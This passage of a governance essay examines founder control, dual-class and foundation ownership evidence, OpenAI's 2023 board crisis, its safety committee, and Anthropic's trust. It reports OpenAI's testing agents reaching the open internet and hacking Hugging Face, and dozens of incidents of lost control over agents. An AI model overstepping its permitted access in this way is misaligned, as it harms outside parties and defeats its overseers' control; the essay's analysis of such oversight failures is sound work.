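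The same reasoning applies inside an AI company. OpenAI's employees brought Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave, and employees could use the same threat to stop a chief executive. If AI systems did most of the staff's work, a threat to resign would be much less effective, as Sutskever and Brockman had already argued about themselves.

The executive in this scenario needs privileged access rather than voting control, and a hired chief executive at OpenAI or Anthropic could also have that access. Founder control matters once somebody becomes suspicious, because a mission body could then bring about the executive's dismissal and nobody at Meta or SpaceX could. But the mission body would first have to find out, and a committee that looks mainly at releases might never examine how executives use an unreleased model.

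These are scenarios, and there is no evidence that any founder of the four companies is planning one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power alone is not enough to show that a catastrophe will follow. Someone who predicts one must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the means of correcting it fail. At present those means include courts, police forces, rival companies and elected governments, all much stronger than any AI developer. The danger depends on future systems being capable enough to overcome or replace them.

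### What Zuckerberg and Musk have said about the risk

Zuckerberg has come to see concentrated power as the greatest danger of AI. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Meta published in August 2026, he called a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and complained that much of what AI developers say is "filled with doom". The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* quotes his statement that there is "no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence". He proposes giving everyone access to AI, partly by publishing models' weights, the numbers learned in training that let other people run and modify a model. Meta released the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer on the same day as the essay.

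The essay is in tension with his own position, since he controls one of the companies that might build superintelligence and nobody at Meta can outvote him. He can fairly reply that he meant control over AI across society, and that publishing the weights gives up much of Meta's control over how people use a model. But he decides whether to publish, and Meta cannot take the weights back afterward. Publishing also raises N. Having many capable developers makes it harder for one person to dominate, but it also means more people might wrongly decide that something dangerous is safe.

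Critics thought Zuckerberg had missed the danger of humanity losing control of AI systems. Platformer wrote that he seemed to fear someone else monopolizing them instead. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that he published the essay days after one of Meta's own models had hacked another company. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, asked what made Meta think anyone could control something far smarter than people. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg about open models, but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's.

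Zuckerberg has long doubted predictions of AI doom, but his policy on openness has moved back and forth. In a live Facebook broadcast in July 2017, he said that people who talked up doomsday scenarios were "pretty irresponsible". In 2024 he argued in an open letter that open-source AI would be safer than the alternatives. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sourced. By August 2026 he was again releasing model weights and describing openness as a form of protection.

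Musk responded to the 2017 broadcast by saying that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. He had compared building AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, and he co-founded OpenAI in 2015, partly as a counterweight to Google (Fortune, 2023). In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. According to OpenAI's timeline, xAI started that same month. Its Grok models have since had serious safety failures.

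At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but even if it were not, he would like to be alive to see it. In September 2026 he supported Amodei's call to slow down. Between 2014 and 2026, he responded to AI by warning the public, founding a nonprofit, asking for a pause, building a competitor and then supporting a slowdown.

A person may change his mind for good reasons, and AI has changed a lot since 2014. Public statements are also poor evidence of private belief, particularly from people with products to sell. But in September 2026 the two men had similar access to the facts and reached opposite conclusions about whether the industry should slow down together, so at least one of them was wrong. Neither man's shareholders or directors could have overruled him by a vote. Musk's remark about wanting to be alive to see it shows another problem,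 which is that someone willing to take a gamble himself may not be a good judge of whether everyone else should have to take it.

### Replies in defense of a single decider

Supporters of founder control can argue that accountability is clearer when one person decides. If xAI releases a dangerous model, nobody will wonder who was responsible. A committee member can say that he relied on his colleagues or voted no, and OpenAI does not publish how its safety committee members vote.

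This point about blame is sound, but blame restrains people only if somebody can act on it. Shareholders cannot dismiss Musk or Zuckerberg. Courts and regulators can punish their companies, but they can also pursue companies that have a committee, as California did when it named the OpenAI Foundation in its lawsuit. A company could also remove most of the uncertainty about who was responsible by recording each committee member's vote and reasons and publishing them later.

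Committees may also diffuse responsibility before a decision, because each member reads the evidence less carefully when he expects the others to catch any problem. If this raises each person's error rate from 20% to 30%, a majority of five would be wrong about 16% of the time, which is still better than a careful founder at 20%. The committee loses its advantage if carelessness raises each member's error rate to about a third, or if the members are less careless than that but think alike. A badly run committee could easily reach that point, so the reply has some force against committees of busy part-time directors.

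A founder can also stop a release in an hour, while a committee may take days to meet. A company can match this speed by letting any one of several people halt a release and requiring a majority to resume it, but this causes more false alarms. If three people each wrongly object to a safe model 10% of the time, independently of one another, at least one will object 27% of the time.

Wrongly holding back a safe and useful model is a serious loss for the company. The public loses much less, because other developers will probably release something similar. If five companies each made this mistake 27% of the time, independently of one another, all five would make it together in fewer than one case in 600. The curse therefore limits how much one company's excess caution harms everyone else.

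Trustees and foundation directors are also few and unelected. A small group can make fewer mistakes than one person, but it has no better claim than a founder to decide what risks the rest of the world should run.

How dangerous such a group could become depends on its powers. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release but cannot order one, and it is hard to seize much power with only a veto. Anthropic's trustees could go further, because the directors they elect can decide who runs a powerful company. Sutskever and Brockman's worry about good intentions applies to the trustees too.

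## Evidence from other industries

Founders held extra votes at newspapers and car companies long before AI companies existed, and European charities have owned breweries and drug makers for generations. Economists have compared such companies with ordinary ones, sometimes using records of thousands of firms. They mostly measured profits, share prices and survival, so their results tell us more about whether these structures work as businesses than about whether they protect people outside the company.

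### What shareholders earned

Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, calculated investors' returns on 9,253 American companies that listed between 1980 and 2024, excluding banks, very cheap shares and a few other categories. He assumed that an investor bought at the first day's closing price and held for three years, or until the company left the exchange or the data ended in December 2025. He then subtracted the return on an established company with a similar market value and a similar ratio of accounting value to market value.

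| Type of company | Number | Average return | Compared with similar established companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 42.7% | 18.6 points better |
| Technology, one class of shares | 3,025 | 19.7% | 2.4 points worse |
| Other industries, dual-class | 615 | 22.9% | 12.1 points worse |
| Other industries, one class of shares | 5,304 | 17.0% | 13.8 points worse |

Outside technology, the share structure made little difference. Within technology, dual-class companies did better by 21 points. But these are averages, which a few enormous winners can raise a lot. The two groups also come from different periods. Almost half of the dual-class technology companies went public between 2015 and 2024, compared with 7% of the others. Comparing each company with an established one over the same years corrects for part of this difference, but probably not all.

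A high return also doesn't prove that founders run their companies well, because returns depend on the price investors paid. Suppose two companies each earn $10 a share every year and pay it all out. Investors distrust the founder who controls one of them, so they pay $80 a share for that company and $100 for the other. They earn 12.5% a year from the founder's company and 10% from the other, although the two businesses perform equally well.

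The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020) published a review of American research that fits this example. Dual-class firms had lower valuations on average but better operating performance than matched firms, and their investors earned at least as much. Investors may therefore have distrusted founders more than the results justified.

### The advantage fades with age

Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, studied 8,277 American companies that listed between 1980 and 2019, of which 695 were dual-class. They matched 563 of the dual-class companies, each with a single-class company in the same industry that had listed within two years of it and had broadly similar assets. Where several companies qualified, they chose the one with the closest profitability. They compared the pairs using Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the accounting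 value of its assets.

At the end of the year of listing, the dual-class companies had an average Q of 3.20 and their partners 2.81, a difference of 14%. Five years later the difference had disappeared. From about the seventh year the dual-class companies had a lower average Q than their partners, and the gap settled at about 0.2. In two of three further checks, the discount appeared only from the ninth year.

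The early advantage came mainly from companies still managed by their founders, especially founders aged 49 or younger. This supports the theory that control protects a founder's vision, at least for a while. But companies with young founders also lost the most value later.

Cremers and colleagues suggest that the decline occurs because a founder's vision matters less once the company has carried it out, and because founders tend to sell shares while keeping their votes. In the first five years after listing, the average stake of founders who managed dual-class companies fell from 30.9% to 22.7%, while the gap between their share of the votes and their share of the company grew. Where this gap had widened for insiders by the seventh and eighth years, a dual-class company's Q fell by about 0.5 relative to companies with one class of shares. Where the gap had not widened, Q fell by about 0.2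 on the same comparison, which could be due to chance.

Meta listed in 2012, so it is well past the age at which the average dual-class company loses its advantage. Zuckerberg's share of the votes exceeds his share of the equity by about 47 percentage points, twice the average gap for insiders in the study eight years after listing. Yet Meta's revenue grew by 26% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so the average is a poor guide to any one company. If SpaceX and Anthropic follow the pattern, their investors will have little reason to complain about founder control until about 2033, regardless of how carefully the companies handle dangerous models before then.

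The main weakness of this evidence is that founders choose their share structures. When investors badly want a company's shares, its founders can insist on extra votes, and the high valuation may later fade for reasons unrelated to those votes. Anthropic's founders could ask for 50.1% of the general vote because buyers were eager to own such a fast-growing company. Cremers and colleagues found little difference in growth. In the first three years, sales rose by 41.9% a year at the dual-class companies and by 39.9% at the companies they were matched with. That makes investor demand a less likely explanation, but investors may have seen strengths that sales figures do not capture.

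Few founders give up their extra votes voluntarily. Only 124 of the 695 dual-class companies merged their share classes within nine years of listing. Their Q rose by 0.14 on average in the year they merged them. A founder with a small stake would receive little of that gain and lose control, and so has a financial reason to refuse even when the change would benefit shareholders as a whole.

### Keeping the votes and selling the shares

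Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, explain why a shrinking stake matters. A manager with few shares has to worry about dismissal. An owner with most of the shares cannot be dismissed but bears most of the losses from his own mistakes. A founder with few shares and most of the votes cannot be dismissed either, and he bears only a small part of the losses.

Suppose a founder owns a fraction a of the company and is considering an action that gives him a private benefit worth B but costs the company L. He bears only aL of the loss, so he gains whenever:

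L < B / a

A founder with a 25% stake would accept a loss to the company of up to $400 million for a private benefit of $100 million, and a founder with a 5% stake would accept up to $2 billion. Cutting a stake from 30% to 25% raises the limit by only $67 million, but cutting it from 10% to 5% raises it by $1 billion.

The table applies the formula to the people who control AI companies.

| Controller | Share of the company | Largest loss worth accepting for a $100 million benefit |
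|---|---|---|
| Musk, counting unearned shares | 46% | $217 million |
| Zuckerberg | 13.4% | $746 million |
| Anthropic's seven founders together | 10% | $1 billion |
| The same founders after giving away 80% | 2% | $5 billion |

Bebchuk and Kastiel also collected the governance documents of American dual-class companies to see how far each controller could reduce their stake without losing control. More than 80% could go below 10% of the equity, and more than 30% could go below 5%. The non-voting stock that Facebook planned in 2016 would have let Zuckerberg go down to about 4%. Bebchuk was an expert in the lawsuit over that plan, as the article discloses. The one-for-one issue of non-voting shares that Meta announced in October 2026 would let Zuckerberg keep his voting majority with about 4.5% of the company if he sold all his new shares.

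Bebchuk and Kastiel summarize earlier research on American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002 that supports their theory. The wider the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the equity, the more chief executives were paid, the more often acquisitions destroyed value, and the less capital spending added to the company's worth. The finding on capital spending is the most relevant to Meta, given how much it is spending on AI.

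The formula can help safety as well as harm it, though. If holding back a risky model for six months cost a company $5 billion, Zuckerberg's share of the loss would be $670 million. Anthropic's founders, after giving away 80% of their stakes, would together lose $100 million. Bebchuk and Kastiel count moving "the world in a direction that the controller favors" as a private benefit, because investors pay for it. If that direction is greater caution, the public benefits too. A founder's motives matter more as his stake shrinks, because he loses less money by pursuing other goals.

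### Companies owned by foundations

Nonprofits called industrial foundations hold controlling stakes in many large Danish companies, including Novo Nordisk, the shipping company Maersk and the brewer Carlsberg. Typically the company's founder donates his shares to the foundation and cannot take them back. The foundation spends the dividends on purposes such as research or the arts, and its charter usually also requires it to preserve the company.

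Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) reported that foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest corporations. They found this striking because the foundations' directors choose their own successors, have no pay tied to profits, and ordinarily cannot be removed by anyone else. Anthropic's trustees are in much the same position. Standard economic theory predicts that foundation-controlled companies will do badly, because nobody in charge gains personally from profit and nobody can buy the company and replace its managers.

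They have generally done about as well as other companies. Thomsen (2018), in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, reviewed the research, including his own.

| Companies compared | Period | Result for those owned by foundations |
|---|---|---|
| A sample of Denmark's 300 largest non-financial companies | 1982–1992 | Similar returns and sales growth, steadier earnings |
| 171 listed Danish companies, 20 of them controlled by foundations | 1996–1999 | Similar stock returns and valuations |
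| All Danish foundation-owned companies against others | 2000–2012 | Large ones more profitable than their peers, small ones less |
| German companies matched by size and industry | Not given in the review | Lower return on equity, no clear difference in return on assets |

Here too, founders decide which companies a foundation will own, so differences in performance may reflect that choice rather than the ownership itself. Thomsen describes one comparison that deals with this problem better than the others. Researchers matched Danish companies that switched to foundation ownership with similar companies that did not, and found no significant difference in performance after the switch. The comparison should have had a good chance of detecting any serious harm.

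Investors in Germany seem to have been less keen on foundation ownership. Share prices rose after 22 announcements that a foundation was reducing its stake in a listed company, but did not fall significantly after 30 announcements of an increase.

Foundations whose directors chose their own successors did no worse financially than those whose directors were appointed by outsiders. This gives some reassurance about Anthropic's trustees, at least on business matters. Among companies owned by foundations, those with more independent boards performed better, which supports the critics of OpenAI's nine shared directors.

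Danish foundations also face a stronger regulator than OpenAI's foundation does. A Danish government agency must approve changes to a foundation's charter and any extraordinary business decision that could endanger its purpose, whereas California's attorney general cannot veto such changes at OpenAI. The Danish agency can also replace a foundation's board, though it rarely does.

### Survival and growth

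*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 Danish companies owned by foundations with about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012. The foundation-owned companies borrowed less, financing 52% of their assets with shareholders' money, compared with 42% for the others. They also closed less often, at a rate of 1.5% compared with 2.8%. Closures include mergers as well as bankruptcies, so part of the difference may be due to foundations refusing to sell. The difference in closures between foundation-owned and family-owned companies was too small to rule out chance.

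Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* quotes Thomsen as saying that industrial foundations live five times longer than other types of companies. The closure rates suggest that foundation-owned companies should last only about twice as long, since their risk of closing is about half as high. The rest of the difference is probably because founders usually donate businesses that have already succeeded, so foundations rarely own companies during their riskiest early years.

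The drawback of foundation ownership was slower growth. Danish companies owned by foundations grew by 4.8% a year from 2000 to 2012, while others grew by 6.7%. At those rates, a foundation-owned company would become 76% larger over 12 years, and another company 118% larger. Thomsen suggests that foundations avoid acquisitions and heavy borrowing because they do not want to weaken their control.

A brewer can grow slowly for 12 years and still sell plenty of beer, but an AI company that did so would probably fall behind the companies building the most capable models. It might become safer and have no influence over the dangerous companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have largely avoided the Danish foundations' difficulty with raising money, because issuing new stock does not dilute their mission bodies' power to elect directors. They still need investors willing to buy that stock.

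Foundation ownership does not always make a company patient, either. In 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has about three-quarters of the votes, wanted a more extensive overhaul of the board than the directors did. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's chair became chair of the company's board. This is one of the few cases of a foundation-owned company in something like a race, and the owner wanted it to move faster.

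### Effects on other people

The most useful evidence on risk comes from Norwegian savings banks. They had no shareholders, and depositors and other interested groups chose the people who ran them. According to Thomsen, researchers found that from 1985 to 2002 the savings banks earned 0.88% a year on their assets, while ordinary commercial banks earned 0.32%. The difference was significant during the banking crisis of 1988 to 1992, because the savings banks had been more cautious with their finances.

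Banks are a better comparison for AI companies than brewers are, because a failing bank can harm people who never dealt with it. The savings banks' record suggests that institutions without shareholders may take fewer risks of this kind. But the savings banks' caution also protected them and turned out to be profitable, so their record is limited evidence about the case that matters most for AI, in which a company would profit from taking a risk that falls mostly on strangers.

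IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a comparison across 28 countries in which foundation-owned companies scored 7.7 to 8.3 points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings. These ratings come closer than profits to measuring how a company treats outsiders. However, they depend heavily on companies' disclosures and policies, and a company could score well while releasing a dangerous product.

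### Hershey

American examples are rare. Since 1969, federal tax law has heavily penalized private foundations that, together with their insiders, hold more than 20% of a company's voting stock. The rule does not cover every kind of charity, and one important exception is the trust that controls Hershey.

Milton Hershey gave most of his fortune to a trust for a school he had founded for orphan boys. By 2002 the trust had about three-quarters of the votes in his chocolate company and about a third of its shares. More than half of the trust's money was in the company, which put the school's funding at risk. In July, news broke that the trustees planned to sell. The share price rose by about a quarter, and the chewing gum company Wrigley eventually offered about $12.5 billion.

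People in Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared for their jobs and protested. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale. A judge issued a temporary injunction in early September, and two weeks later the trustees voted 10 to 7 to abandon their plan. The state then passed a law making it harder for such trustees to sell control.

The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that the intervention cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million that would have gone to the trust. An attorney general is supposed to protect a charity's beneficiaries, here the school's children, but Fisher mainly protected the town. Fisher's defenders could reply that Milton Hershey built both the town and the school and would not have wanted either to suffer.

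OpenAI is the closest parallel to Hershey, because its Foundation is also a charity supervised by an attorney general. In the Hershey case, the attorney general had no veto, but within about two months of the news got a court order that stopped the controlling charity from selling the company. If the OpenAI Foundation tried to give up the stock that lets it appoint directors, California's attorney general would get 21 days' notice and could use that time to ask a court for a similar order.

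That power is much less suited to a dispute over a model. Selling a company takes months, which leaves time for a hearing, but OpenAI could release a model in an afternoon. An elected official may also put local voters ahead of the charity's purpose. If the Foundation's safety committee halted OpenAI's best model for a year and thousands of Californians were about to lose their jobs, the attorney general could face pressure to side with the company.

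## What the oversight bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic have done

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman on a video call. They needed no one's permission, whereas Pennsylvania's attorney general had needed a judge to stop Hershey's trustees. Within five days Altman had his job back and most of the directors who dismissed him had lost their seats.

The oversight bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic have since used their powers less publicly. Some of what they did became known only through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

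### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit then had six directors. Three worked at the company: Altman, Greg Brockman (its president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist). The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were outsiders without equity in OpenAI. The nonprofit controlled the business, and a majority of its directors could dismiss the chief executive or remove one another, so Sutskever and the three outsiders had enough votes to do either.

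On Friday 17 November, at about noon in California, the four directors told Altman that he was fired. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company that evening. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the firing minutes before the public did.

On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, and had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's finances, safety or security. Investors were already pressing for Altman's return. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt.

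Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but he and the board could not agree on who should replace the directors. Murati had by then taken his side, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. According to press reports, the directors also asked Dario Amodei whether he would take over and merge OpenAI with Anthropic, and he declined. Around midnight Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there.

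By Monday night more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 or so employees had signed a letter telling the directors to reinstate the two men and resign. The signatories wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

Microsoft's chief technology officer promised on Tuesday to match the pay of OpenAI employees who moved to Microsoft. Shear reportedly threatened to quit unless the directors gave him documentation of their reasons for firing Altman. Late that evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined.

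In return, the directors got Altman to accept an investigation by outside lawyers, and neither he nor Brockman regained his board seat at first.

### Why a lawful decision failed

The law firm WilmerHale completed the investigation in March 2024. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the directors had rushed, had not warned any of the people whose support they needed, and had given Altman no chance to answer their concerns. Altman then rejoined the board. The lawyers had reported to Taylor and Summers, who had gained their board seats through the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI did not publish the full findings.

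The directors had a stronger case than they disclosed. Sutskever later testified that he had sent the three outsiders a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct, based largely on material from Murati. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If the directors had told staff this on the Friday, some might still have sided with Altman, but they could have compared two accounts. Instead, staff had one sentence about candor and a memo in which Lightcap ruled out most of the serious explanations.

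Employees also had a financial reason to support Altman's return. An employee with OpenAI equity worth $3 million at the price of the planned sale could probably sell some of it within months if he returned. If he stayed away and her colleagues left, the equity might be worth very little, but she could move to Microsoft at the same pay. Signing the letter carried almost no risk for her because signers said only that they might resign, and each new signature made staying behind look worse for everyone else. Many employees also admired Altman, so money does not fully explain their support.

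The directors could have held out. The employees' letter complained that the directors had told managers that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Because their duty was to humanity, they may have been legally right. But Microsoft already had a license to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computers. If 700 people had moved there, the same work would have continued outside the nonprofit's control, at a company whose directors answered to ordinary shareholders.

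WilmerHale's findings give some support to the view that the employee revolt was a healthy correction of a hasty board. But the same letter could have had the same effect on directors who had excellent reasons they could not make public. A board worried about a dangerous model could easily be in that position.

### The delays that OpenAI's committee requested

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has delayed model releases, a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit on 12 May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain. The committee had delayed other releases without a formal request because it wanted more data before its final review. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

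Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that a mission body at an AI company has changed what the company did. He was under oath, and OpenAI's staff could easily have contradicted a false claim. Not For Private Gain, which criticizes OpenAI on most points, rated the company compliant with its promise that the committee could require such measures.

It is hard to say how much the delays achieved, because Kolter did not name the models or explain what worried the committee, and OpenAI has not said how long it waited. A delay could mean a week for an extra test or two months for better safeguards.

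Managers may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because it has only asked for things they did not much mind giving. Nobody has yet seen what happens when the committee insists on a delay that Altman thinks is a serious mistake. Counting only the two formal requests could also understate the committee's influence, because a manager who expects a halt may improve the safeguards before asking for approval.

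### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the intrusion lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The incident was the first serious test of the SSC. OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the hacking tests in the weeks before it.

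| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 26 May | Models in testing reach the open internet, and an internal team notices |
| 27 June | Staff connect suspicious activity to a hacking test, and advise that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI repairs |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
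| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

Not For Private Gain assembled most of these dates from OpenAI's disclosures. Metz and Stone give the May date in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, where they also quote the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Nothing public shows whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. It probably heard little. The team that saw the first signs in May did not understand them, according to Not For Private Gain, and staff had little reason to tell a committee of part-time directors about something they considered minor. If the committee did know, the failure looks worse, because its members could have asked why the tests were continuing.

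The committee's power to halt a release would not have helped, because OpenAI was not releasing anything. Its oversight also covers development, so Kolter could properly have asked a question in late June, but only if he knew there was something to ask about.

In late July, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). OpenAI published the results on 26 August. It had also let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records and publish their own findings. These unusually detailed disclosures are the reason outsiders can draw up a timeline.

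They left out the committee's own role. In September, Not For Private Gain said it was still unclear whether the committee had known of the earlier failures. The arrangement was awkward because the committee was overseeing an inquiry into events it may itself have missed. Investigators reporting to someone else, perhaps the attorney general, would have been freer to ask what the committee had known.

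### What critics said, and OpenAI's reply

Not For Private Gain called the attack foreseeable and avoidable. It judged OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with three commitments: the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety questions, the promise to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and the requirement that most of OpenAI Group's directors be independent. Its evidence that the mission-only rule was broken is mostly the incident itself, which is not enough, because careless staff can cause an accident even if a company's directors care only about safety. The evidence on resources is better, since there was no sign that the committee had any staff. The group accepted that OpenAI meets a narrow definition of independence, because Altman is the only director who works for the company.

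The group also found that OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework since April 2025. The framework therefore did not mention the committee's new powers, and it contained no safeguards for models at its highest danger level, "critical". OpenAI decided that its Astra model had reached that level in hacking before it had written any such safeguards. Committee members who are unsure of their own technical judgment can still ask whether managers followed the written rules, but in this case there were none.

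*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) describes the attack as a foreseeable governance failure and presumes that the decisions behind it reached Altman. The timeline suggests instead that people well below him decided, as each problem came up, that they could continue.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed OpenAI as a whole, calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. According to Xinhua, his complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. No court has tested the claim. If it is true, it matters a great deal whether the committee was told about all of the incidents or only those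 disclosed publicly.

In response, OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what its models had done. It cited the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. The reply covers only what the company did after the attack and does not explain what the SSC knew beforehand.

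### Three dismissals

Part-time directors learn about danger mainly from employees, either directly or through managers. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). Korbak said the company had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He described communicating with METR as his job. Wang said OpenAI had cited her access to an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department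 to remove it.

On 8 October the three published a letter addressed to the SSC and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking anything and said their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The SSC does not appear to have replied publicly.

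Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the dismissals, and OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish. The effect on other employees does not depend on who is right. Suppose a company gets three warning signs before an accident, and each has an independent 30% chance of being reported to the committee by an employee. The chance that the committee hears of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If employees who are unsure of the rules become more cautious about speaking up, and the chance for each sign drops to 10%, the overall chance falls to about 27%.

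Some evidence suggests that at least some directors still hear from researchers directly. Korbak and colleagues wrote that Balesni had discussed his work on monitoring with board members. But Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, also left and described the company's approach as fixing problems only after they appear.

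In 2023, OpenAI employees forced out most of the board by threatening to leave, and many of them posted the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Korbak and colleagues ended their letter with the same words. In 2026, 394 employees had signed a petition on slowing AI development, but no comparable revolt followed the three dismissals. If staff will leave to defend a chief executive but stay when he loses safety researchers, they strengthen him against any committee.

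On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI announced agreements to let four outside groups work inside the company. METR was one of them, despite fears that OpenAI would drop it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for settling disputes and publishing results.

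These groups could give the committee the technical help it has lacked, particularly if they can raise concerns with Kolter without asking a manager first. But they work by agreement with the company they assess, which could decline to renew that agreement.

### How Anthropic's trust filled its seats

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has never had a public crisis and has mostly appointed directors to Anthropic's board. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust would choose a majority of the board within four years. TIME reported in 2024 that the trust would have the right to do so by November 2024. The directors it chose did not become a majority until April 2026, about 17 months after that date.

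| Date | Change | Trust's directors on the board |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps joins | 1 of 4 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings joins | 2 of 5 |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell joins | 3 of 6 |
| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joins | 4 of 7 |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 3 of 6 |

The majority lasted little more than a month. loops presumed that Kreps, a technology executive, left because of a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty on 7 October, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. When Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment, it did not say that the trust had chosen him, so loops worked this out by elimination.

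The trust also had vacancies. Of the five trustees Anthropic named in 2023, only Neil "Buddy" Shah remained by October 2026. Jason Matheny left in December 2023 and Paul Christiano in April 2024, both because of their other work. Anthropic (2026) announced Ben Bernanke's appointment on 9 July. Christopher Stubbs filled one of two vacancies on 21 October, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. Just before he joined, the trust had three members, so if it decided by majority, two people could choose most of the directors of a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

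Suitable people are hard to find because they must understand AI or large organizations, have no business with Anthropic or its rivals, and not want to please its founders. The trustees may have waited for the right candidates, and Anthropic met the deadline it had set itself in 2023. But the empty board seat left Dario Amodei with the tie-breaking vote, which helped him whether or not anyone intended it.

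### Mythos and the pledge to pause

In the trust's best-known involvement in a release, the trustees reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the rollout of Claude Mythos in April 2026. That is to their credit, but Anthropic's managers also favored the limit, so the episode does not show that the trustees could have imposed it over the managers' objections.

Accounts of the trust's authority also differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions, though the prospectus gives it power only through board seats. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* describes the trust as advising leaders on major decisions about AI risks. This description best fits the trust's role over Mythos.

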